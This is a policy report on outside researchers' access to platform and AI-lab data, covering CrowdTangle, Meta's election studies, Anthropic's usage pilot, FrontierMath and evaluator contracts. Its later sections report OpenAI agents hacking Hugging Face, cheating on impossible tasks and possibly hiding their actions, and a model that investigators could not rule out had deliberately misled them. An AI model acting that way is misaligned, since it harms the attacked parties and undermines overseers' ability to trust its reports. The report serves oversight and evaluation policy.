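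Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, said that Facebook acted hours after the team told it that they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The timing is suspicious, but Facebook had been threatening to act for most of a year, and its motive isn't clear from the public record. Levine didn't try to determine the motive, though he wrote that he hoped Facebook wasn't using privacy as a pretext.

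The damage went beyond NYU. According to Flux (2021), Edelson said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists, including some who studied vaccine misinformation, had lost data they received through the project. The legal risk of collecting data without a platform's consent also worried people who weren't involved, and it limited funding. Rebekah Tromble, who runs a research institute at George Washington University, thought the law should protect projects like NYU's, but she said in the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Platforms vs. PhDs* that her institute couldn't fund tools of this kind because of its obligations to the university and its own donors.

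### The closure of CrowdTangle

Meta, formerly Facebook, owned CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread across its platforms. Ortutay (2024) reported in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* that journalists, academics and watchdogs used it widely. Meta rejected appeals to keep the tool open until early 2025 and closed it on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election.

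Meta offered a replacement, the Content Library, which it said would meet new legal data-sharing requirements and its own privacy standards. Researchers have to apply for access, and most news organisations don't qualify because they aren't nonprofits, according to heise online's *Final end* (2024). The library also limited what users could download and didn't let them follow individual public figures' accounts.

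*Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a survey of CrowdTangle users before it closed. Of the 36 who replied, 32 expected the closure to hinder their work. Eleven had applied for access to Meta's Content Library, and four had gained it. The sample is small, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. One academic institution said it would probably stop working with Facebook data altogether, so a general shutdown could end an institution's research on Facebook without singling it out.

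### Independence by permission

Meta's partnership with academics to study the 2020 US election was its most careful attempt to make research on its own platforms credible. The team planned 17 papers and published the first four in July 2023. In some experiments, Meta changed what consenting users saw on Facebook or Instagram, which no outsider could have done alone. For example, it showed posts in chronological order instead of letting its software rank them.

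The academics knew that readers would suspect them of working for Meta, so they adopted safeguards. They took no money from the company. Joshua Tucker, one of their leaders, told Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". They registered their plans for more than a dozen studies in advance (Annenberg School for Communication, *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*). They also had the final say on methods and interpretation, and hired their own press team.

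Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison observed the research partnership between Meta and the academics. He sat in on 350 online meetings, interviewed people on both sides and read drafts, emails and the project's rules. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it was "independence by permission", meaning that the academics were free to do honest work within limits Meta had set. He also concluded that it shouldn't be a model for other partnerships.

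*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) includes an account of the limits Meta set on its research with outside academics. Meta paid for the studies and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It wouldn't let the academics invent new features to test, such as a change to the feed that might reduce polarisation. Meta kept the raw data, although the academics could check the code and watch Meta's staff run it.

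The academics also needed to know what to ask for. One group wanted data on who follows whom and understood that Meta couldn't provide it. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team on the same project had a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or Meta had withheld something. Former Meta employees had told him that its researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more.

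Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on users' feeds first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The academics had their own reasons to agree, because experiments were quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. As a result, the first headlines were about how little Facebook's design seemed to affect people's politics.

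Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full independence and didn't answer to the company. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Some of the academics and *Science* disagreed with his account. Meta had wanted to publish his statement before the papers appeared, but held it back when the academics objected. The safeguards let the academics control their conclusions, but not how Meta presented them.

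A more serious problem came to light the following year. Around the start of November 2020, in the middle of the experiments, Meta had made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed to reduce the spread of untrustworthy news about the election. One of the 2023 papers compared this ranked feed with a chronological feed but didn't mention the changes. If the ranking was temporarily better at filtering out misinformation, the comparison would make Facebook's normal ranking look better than it was.

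Five scientists made this argument in a letter to *Science*, which Jackson (2024) discusses in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. According to University College Dublin, where one of them now works, the changes reduced users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, and Facebook reversed them in March 2021. In an editorial printed alongside the letter, *Science* warned that Meta's measures might have affected the paper's conclusions. The paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system could have produced different results, but readers couldn't know that Meta had changed the system during the study.

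The critics haven't shown that the paper's findings about political attitudes were wrong, since seeing less misinformation doesn't necessarily make people less polarised. But their letter shows the limits of the study's safeguards. Unpaid academics can follow a registered plan with an observer watching and still measure something unusual, because the company controls the system they are studying. An AI lab could similarly tighten a model's safeguards while an evaluator is testing them, and a good result would then be weak evidence of how the model behaved before the test or would behave after it.

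### AI researchers without a contract

Most people who test AI models have no agreement with a lab beyond its standard customer terms. Those terms usually forbid jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. But someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack has to try what an attacker would.

Suppose a graduate student finds wording that gets a chatbot to explain how to write malware. She repeats the test a hundred times to measure how often it works, and the lab's automated system suspends her account. The lab may not have known she was a researcher. She can no longer finish the measurement or check whether the lab has fixed the flaw, and if she publishes what she has, she will be admitting she broke the lab's terms of use.

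Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and their colleagues, which found that none of seven leading AI developers had policies that fully protected outside researchers. The summary also says that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. It doesn't count the suspensions, so we can't tell from it how common they are or how many were deliberate. The risk is enough to make a cautious university hesitate, as Tromble's institute did over scraping.

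Selective early access puts researchers who don't have it at a further disadvantage. A lab may let a few evaluators test a model before launch, so their findings appear when public interest is highest. Everyone else has to wait until the model goes on sale, and then work under terms that may forbid the most revealing tests. An evaluator that loses early access can still publish findings, but it has to start later and under the same terms as everyone else.

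### Safe harbours and a legal right to data

Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a commitment by labs not to sue or ban people for good-faith safety research. Software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws, and the US Department of Justice also has safeguards for these researchers. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same protection for AI safety research.

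A safe harbour would let the graduate student finish her measurements and report the flaw under her own name. It wouldn't protect someone who used the malware or sold the wording to criminals. It also wouldn't oblige a lab to share an unreleased model, its internal logs or any other material that customers can't see. A promise not to ban their ordinary accounts would be of limited use to researchers like METR's, who depend on that material.

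The hardest part is deciding who is acting in good faith. Attackers could call themselves researchers, and a lab that assumed good intent behind every prompt would make its safeguards easier to defeat. But if the lab alone decides, it could refuse protection to the people who embarrass it most. An outside body could judge disputed cases, though it would need funding and the lab would have to accept its decisions.

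Labs have adopted safe harbours for outside researchers only in part, and unevenly. In July 2023 many of the largest AI companies promised the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. By February 2025 some of them paid researchers who found security flaws, but few offered concrete protection for wider safety research, such as testing whether a model produces dangerous advice. Stanford HAI wants policymakers to make safe harbours a priority because they would let a wider and more independent range of people carry out more evaluations.

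European law goes further for social media: Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to let qualified researchers use publicly available data. CAAD's *Meta sunsets Crowdtangle* notes that Meta's tool CrowdTangle inspired this rule, which some called "the CrowdTangle provision". Researchers can also apply for non-public data to study risks to society, such as threats to elections. A national regulator decides whether they qualify, so a platform can't reserve its data for academics it likes. The platform can, however, ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

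| | Safe harbour | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers gain | Freedom from lawsuits and bans | Access to data |
| Who has to act | A lab that makes the promise, or a legislature | The largest platforms and search engines |
| Who decides which researchers qualify | Usually the lab, unless it appoints someone else | For non-public data, a national regulator |
| What it leaves out | Anything ordinary users can't see | AI models in general |

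Researchers' legal right to data hasn't stopped platforms from controlling how useful that data is. Meta closed CrowdTangle after the EU's Digital Services Act took effect. Two days later, the European Commission formally asked Meta to explain what it was doing about transparency, as Fortune's *Meta pulled its disinformation tracker from Facebook* (2024) reported. In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data, which Meta disputed. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

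Those cases took a long time, and a study of an election loses much of its value if the data arrive a year late. Still, researchers whom Meta turns away can complain to a regulator that can fine the company. An AI evaluator that loses access to an unreleased model has no comparable right under the Act.

### Anthropic's usage data pilot

Anthropic has tried voluntary data access. In August 2026 it published the first results of a pilot in which three outside groups, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, studied how people use its Claude models. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

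Each group of researchers wrote a list of questions, such as what task the user was working on or whether Claude had pushed back. Claude answered the questions for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic's software grouped similar answers into clusters. The researchers received a description of each cluster and the number of conversations in it, but never saw the conversations themselves. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats, while METR studied Claude Code, a tool for programmers.

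Anthropic's contracts let it review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, the company's confidential information, and accuracy. It otherwise had no say over the findings, and the agreements explicitly allowed the groups to publish results inconvenient for Anthropic. These terms are narrower than a right to approve a paper, but "confidential information" could cover a great deal, depending on how the contracts define it, and a reviewer can use the accuracy ground to argue about emphasis.

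Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives unusually precise figures for what the company changed or removed before the researchers saw the data.

| Group | Share of reviewed clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it told the researchers its reasons and withheld only descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards, while sharing most other evidence of misuse. The security concern is legitimate, but withholding these descriptions prevents outsiders from studying one of the more important ways Claude can fail. The Oxford figure excludes a question that Anthropic removed because it suspected poor wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic may well have been right, but nobody outside the company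 could read the conversations to check.

The groups then had about 60 days to analyse their data and send Anthropic an initial write-up. Anthropic asked for some corrections to their descriptions of its method. It says the conclusions are entirely the researchers' own.

Early findings were mostly comfortable for the company. Stanford found that more than half of the conversations involved people giving Claude consequential tasks, often legal or financial, and that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them. Oxford found that users were more positive when Claude was warm and tended to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR's preliminary results suggested that newer models save programmers more time. Only Stanford had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced the results. None of these findings seriously tests the promise about inconvenient results.

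The method also limits what kind of criticism could emerge. Claude judged conversations that Claude itself had taken part in, which would earn a low grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale if this were an audit. METR partly addressed this by comparing Claude's estimates of task times with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found a correlation. Anthropic warns that the tool tends to exaggerate problems, for example by describing ordinary agreement as flattery, so the bias needn't favour the company. Anthropic also advises researchers not to use the clusters to estimate how common different harms are. The sample excluded business customers and anyone who reached Claude through their own software.

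Anthropic paid for the analysis and chose groups partly because it already knew and trusted them. Meta had likewise drawn its academics from people connected with Social Science One. This is sensible for a first attempt, but if it continued, researchers with a record of unfavourable findings might never get access, and the published studies would look more favourable without anyone censoring them. Anthropic had outside specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the results, and they failed. Anthropic didn't describe any similar check on the researchers' independence, such as an observer with Wagner's access.

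Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and hasn't decided how far to expand it. It has published the data that the three groups received, so anyone can reanalyse those clusters without permission. A researcher with a new question about the underlying conversations still has to apply to Anthropic.

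## What does a funder gain by controlling a name, a benchmark or a label?

Anthropic's pilot gave three research groups data they couldn't have got elsewhere, and it let Anthropic mention Stanford, Oxford and METR in its announcement. A company that works with respected outsiders can benefit from their reputation. It can also put its own name on a research centre, or own the test an outside group uses to measure the company's models. Each arrangement can change what the public believes even if nobody alters a finding.

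### Borrowed credibility

METR's earliest work with labs shows how a name can suggest more assurance than the work supports. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, METR, then a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested early versions for dangerous abilities. OpenAI described this work in the system card, a technical document it published at launch. METR also did early tests for Anthropic.

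METR later wrote that nobody should consider its work on GPT-4 or Claude an audit. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and said the work did not provide meaningful oversight.

A launch document that names a respected nonprofit as a tester can lead readers to assume more than the testing arrangement guarantees. They will probably assume that the nonprofit tested the version on sale, and they may also assume that it would have warned the public about an alarming result and that the company would have delayed the launch. ARC's evaluation team, now called METR, never had the final version of GPT-4, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, both areas where weaknesses had held earlier versions back. The team worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found,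 and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI disclosed some of these limits. The system card said that ARC couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further) and would have to fine-tune the final version before it could judge the risks reliably. But a journalist or customer may remember only that ARC tested GPT-4. METR said there had been "some confusion" about its role and didn't accuse either lab of causing it.

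Being named in a famous launch also helps the evaluator raise money and recruit, which gives it a reason to leave a flattering misunderstanding uncorrected. METR corrected this one, but readers can't count on every evaluator to do the same. Labs could prevent much of the confusion by stating, next to the evaluator's name, which version it tested, for how long, and whether it may publish its own account.

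### Use-of-name clauses

Universities have long used contracts to limit how sponsors use their names. Texas State University never lets a sponsor use its name to imply that it endorses a product, and it requires written approval before a sponsor mentions it in an advertisement or press release. AI labs protect their own names in a similar way. OpenAI forbids people who build apps on its services from suggesting that it supports or certifies them. An evaluator could ask for the same protection, including the right to approve any sentence about its work in a launch document.

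These clauses often bind both sides. *Research Agreement*, a 1980s model contract for sponsored university research, bars the sponsor and the university from using each other's names in publicity without written approval. A separate clause protects the researchers' freedom to publish. The sponsor sees drafts in advance, but it can delay publication only so that the university can file a patent application.

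Under that contract, a university could publish a paper showing that its sponsor's product is dangerous, but would need the sponsor's permission to name the company in a press release about the paper. The contract doesn't define "publicity", so a cautious university lawyer might apply the rule to blog posts and interviews too. An AI evaluator bound by the same terms could publish a critical report and then struggle to draw attention to it.

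A broader clause to protect a name can also give its owner control over publication. The University of Hong Kong's *Exclusion clause on the use of the University's name* forbids a sponsor to publish anything in a way that would damage the university's reputation or interests, and requires the sponsor to get the university's approval before publishing the research findings. A university has good reason to want this, since a company might quote its research selectively. But a lab with the same power over an evaluator could block almost any unfavourable report.

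### Centres that carry a company's name

Donors often get their name on a professorship or research centre in return for a gift. The name alone gives a donor no say over the research, but the gift agreement may give them some. A company's name is usually a trademark, which raises a further problem because the centre needs a licence to use it.

A trademark is supposed to show the public whose standards a product or service meets. Under US law, an owner can lose its rights in a mark by licensing it without supervising the quality of what licensees offer, which lawyers call naked licensing. A licence therefore usually lets the owner set standards, inspect the work and withdraw the name if the work falls short.

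Suppose a lab licenses its name to a university's AI safety centre. The centre reports that the lab's newest model is easy to misuse, and the lab calls the research sloppy and ends the licence. The centre can still publish, but it has to change its name and web address and explain to other donors why the lab left. Its director might consider these consequences before choosing the next project. Trademark law doesn't require the lab to judge the centre's conclusions, so a contract could leave research quality to the university and bar the lab from ending the licence over a finding.

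For AI safety research, this danger is an inference from trademark law and ordinary contract terms, not from a documented case of a lab punishing a centre this way.

University donors' powers are better documented. The Charles Koch Foundation and other donors paid for professors at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre that uses George Mason University's name but raises its own money. In 2018 the university released agreements from 2003 to 2011, some of which gave donors two of the five seats on the committees that selected these professors. Donors also had seats on boards that could recommend removing a professor who didn't meet agreed standards. The university kept the final say over appointments, but its president, Ángel Cabrera, acknowledged that the agreements fell short of the academic independence he expected.

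With two of the five votes, the donors can't force through an appointment, but they can help keep an unwelcome candidate off the shortlist. They would then have influenced the centre's output, much as the sponsor does in Holman and Bruner's model, even if the professors were free to write whatever they liked.

### What critics may call a company

Trademark law generally lets critics name a company without a licence, even in the headline of a hostile report, as long as they don't suggest that the company endorses them. An evaluator can therefore publish a report saying that GPT-4 failed its test. It would run a greater risk of a trademark claim if it put OpenAI's logo on the cover or called itself the GPT Safety Institute. False statements of fact can still lead to a defamation claim.

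OpenAI's *Design Guidelines* describe "OpenAI", "ChatGPT" and "GPT" as the company's property. A trademark doesn't let a company stop people from discussing its products, but a contract can impose stricter limits than trademark law does. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a line from OpenAI's terms of use that lets customers use OpenAI's name and logo only as its brand guidelines allow. Most people who test ChatGPT have accepted some version of those terms. A court might well refuse to apply that line to ordinary criticism, but a company could still quote it in a threatening letter, as Network Associates quoted its notice to the magazine that reviewed its firewall.

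### FrontierMath

A lab can also own a benchmark. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI built for OpenAI, measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but its contract terms and their effects are unusually well documented.

In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a math benchmark with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch kept almost all the problems unpublished so that AI models couldn't learn the answers in training. Existing models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%.

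Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support on the same day, in the fifth version of its paper. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the acknowledgement was a single sentence thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". It didn't mention that OpenAI could see the problems. OpenAI's access became public in January 2025, after a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

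Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It could see all of them, and all the solutions except those to a 50-problem holdout set, which Epoch was still preparing so that it could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch requested that permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

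For about ten weeks, the public believed that no AI company could see the FrontierMath test, which made o3's score look like a strong result on an independent benchmark. The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

The mathematicians had their own grievance. Epoch had made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems or work on them in online editors, but many didn't know that an AI company was paying. The LessWrong post says that some of the paper's named authors probably didn't know either. Some people join such projects to warn the public about AI's progress, and they wouldn't want to help a lab make its models more capable. The post also says that many people will accept less money from a nonprofit than from OpenAI.

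Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal. Epoch had told some of them that a lab was funding the work, but not which one. Epoch later said that the contract had allowed it to tell every contributor about the lab funding without naming the lab. The contract therefore explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but not why so many contributors didn't know that a lab was involved.

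### Did OpenAI's access help its models?

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, who worked at OpenAI, went further and wrote that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would reassure people, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it.

A lab can benefit from a private benchmark without training on it. Its engineers can run the test on many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. A competitor that has to ask Epoch to test a finished model learns only how good that model is. The mathematicians seem to have started writing problems only around September 2024, so OpenAI had little time to do this before o3, but it has had the problems ever since.

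Epoch couldn't confirm the 25.2% when OpenAI announced it. Besiroglu implied in his apology that the holdout set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said his team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet.

In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of o3, which scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or better supporting software.

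The holdout set later allowed a more direct check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with how it did on problems whose solutions Epoch had withheld. Tier 4 contains the benchmark's hardest problems.

| Difficulty | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
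| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its model should have done better on the problems in the middle column. It did in Tiers 1–3, but it did much worse in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison could easily miss a moderate advantage. Tiers 1–3 had only 53 problems with withheld solutions, so a rough calculation puts the true gap anywhere from about 5 points in favour of those problems to 25 points in favour of the ones OpenAI had solutions to. The comparison also can't detect any benefit from seeing the questions alone, because OpenAI had the text of all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3.

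Secrecy also limited how many people could find mistakes in the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI's ownership was only one reason for the secrecy, but it meant that Epoch needed OpenAI's agreement to show the problems to another lab or an outside reviewer.

### What Epoch changed

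Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access to future contributors before they start, and to the public. It now states on its FrontierMath results pages that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement, and published a score of 2% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. It also noted that connection errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

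Epoch has also changed the ownership terms for its newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in full in July 2026. The benchmark consists of problems that no mathematician had solved when Epoch chose them, and a program called a verifier checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and will sell access to the verifiers to anyone. OpenAI can no longer decide whether its competitors see the material, though it was still the only buyer in September.

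Buying access to the verifiers lets OpenAI check its models' attempts in private, as often as it likes. This may not be much of an advantage for some problems, such as one that asks for a particular grid of 668 rows and columns. In August Epoch provisionally marked that problem as solved by AI after a researcher at Anthropic, which hadn't bought the verifiers, reported a solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

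## What terms do AI labs now set for outside evaluators?

Epoch could set its own terms for its newer benchmark because it owned the problems. Evaluators who want to study a lab's unreleased models or internal records have less leverage because the lab owns everything they need. Their terms became much better between 2023 and late 2026, but they still differ between labs, and OpenAI applied different rules to two projects in the same summer.

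### From confidential pilots to the Frontier Risk Report

When METR tested GPT-4 in 2023, it had to keep its work confidential and never received the final version. OpenAI later gave outside testers more access. It wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received both early versions and final launch candidates. But METR said it had relatively little time with o3 and thought that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of risks ranging from deception to cyberattacks and let the testers use their own methods, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

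Testing alone can't tell an evaluator everything it needs to know. For instance, only the developer would know if it had trained the model in a way that makes the results misleading. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" during the GPT-5 evaluation, and the answers made METR more confident in its results, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). This was an early form of attestation, in which a lab formally states that something is true so that an evaluator can rely on it without checking. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what had been redacted from the public report. The list included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some of the checklist's wording, so readers couldn't see all of the questions and answers. Sato said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

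In 2025, Anthropic wrote its own report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work and asked METR to review the argument. METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In May 2026, METR published a review of another Anthropic risk report, on the danger of AI automating AI research, and found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion changed after the company replied.

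METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also shows that a right to comment on redactions doesn't cover evidence a company never puts in its report. Anthropic based much of its argument on internal evidence that it only summarised, such as a survey of how its staff used its models. It hadn't asked METR to comment on any particular redaction, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the evidence itself.

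For the Frontier Risk Report, published later in the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could withdraw from the project silently, but none of them could veto the report. METR has acknowledged holding back some criticism to maintain good relations with them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

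After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what had happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist did the work. OpenAI chose the two organisations, but it's unclear who chose the three people. They took no payment, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

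On July 29 the team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had publicly proposed, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. Of the seven, this question was the most likely to shift some of the blame from the model to the test. It was still a reasonable question, and the answer was informative because many of the tasks were impossible, which had pushed agents towards cheating.

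The agreement left out several questions that could have embarrassed OpenAI more. The team couldn't assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The dates also excluded the agents' use of similar message boards in training since May and the later stages of a breach of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI had already disclosed both at a security conference, but nobody independent was checking that part of its account.

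OpenAI first planned for the team to spend two days on its premises. At that point the team had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the team flagged gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit, it gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team had about 1,300 transcripts across both sets.

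To check whether this larger collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Other evaluators could use the same check without trusting the lab's choice of transcripts, but they would need an accurate copy of the board. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the team would have had less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually used, all chosen by the company.

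The investigators still couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Most of the transcripts were far too long to read, so the team used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. Sol was an OpenAI model, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and said they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

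OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text except a broad description of the scope and terms. The investigators marked one place where OpenAI had removed context about how it trained and used the main model. They stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the text's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after receiving OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI published its own report the same day, based partly on the investigators' work, but didn't show it to them beforehand.

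Reuters reported that the investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Even an evaluator with nothing to gain personally, including future access, might soften a report so that other labs will let outsiders in after the next accident.

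Redwood and METR worked under stricter publication terms elsewhere at OpenAI that summer. From July 21 to August 11, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, someone accompanied the researchers on site and they worked on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier work, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, though they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. Keeping the summary short is justified because details of the monitoring system would help an attacker, but that risk doesn't explain why evaluators couldn't tell readers that OpenAI had cut something from it.

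### The negotiations of autumn 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised better terms. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

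The companies took a harder line in private, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. As late as October 5, both labs wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators working inside the companies would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Another account suggested that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

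One of Reuters' sources said the negotiators had also discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators, and stopping evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets, but employees would probably speak less freely about a safety problem with a company observer in the room. Limiting evaluators to one lab at a time would reduce the number available in a field with only a few hundred specialists, and would make it harder for any of them to compare labs.

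Anthropic replied that "significant control" didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

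Neither reply contradicts the central claim outright. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, the evaluators with the least power to refuse. OpenAI's position depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator couldn't publish confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies often use such terms, but if the definition covers most of what an evaluator learns inside a lab, the company can block much of what the evaluator might publish, even without a formal veto. The sources were anonymous. The talks were also still changing when Reuters published its report, so the report describes the labs' opening positions better than their final ones.

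More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On October 14, METR proposed that labs let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Evaluators in its lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, according to Reuters. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and receive access like an employee's.

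METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026). The METR staff still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

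Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it and METR have defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms improve on the Hugging Face terms, under which OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. How well they protect METR depends on how the categories are worded, since "commercially sensitive" could cover one technical figure or a whole chapter.

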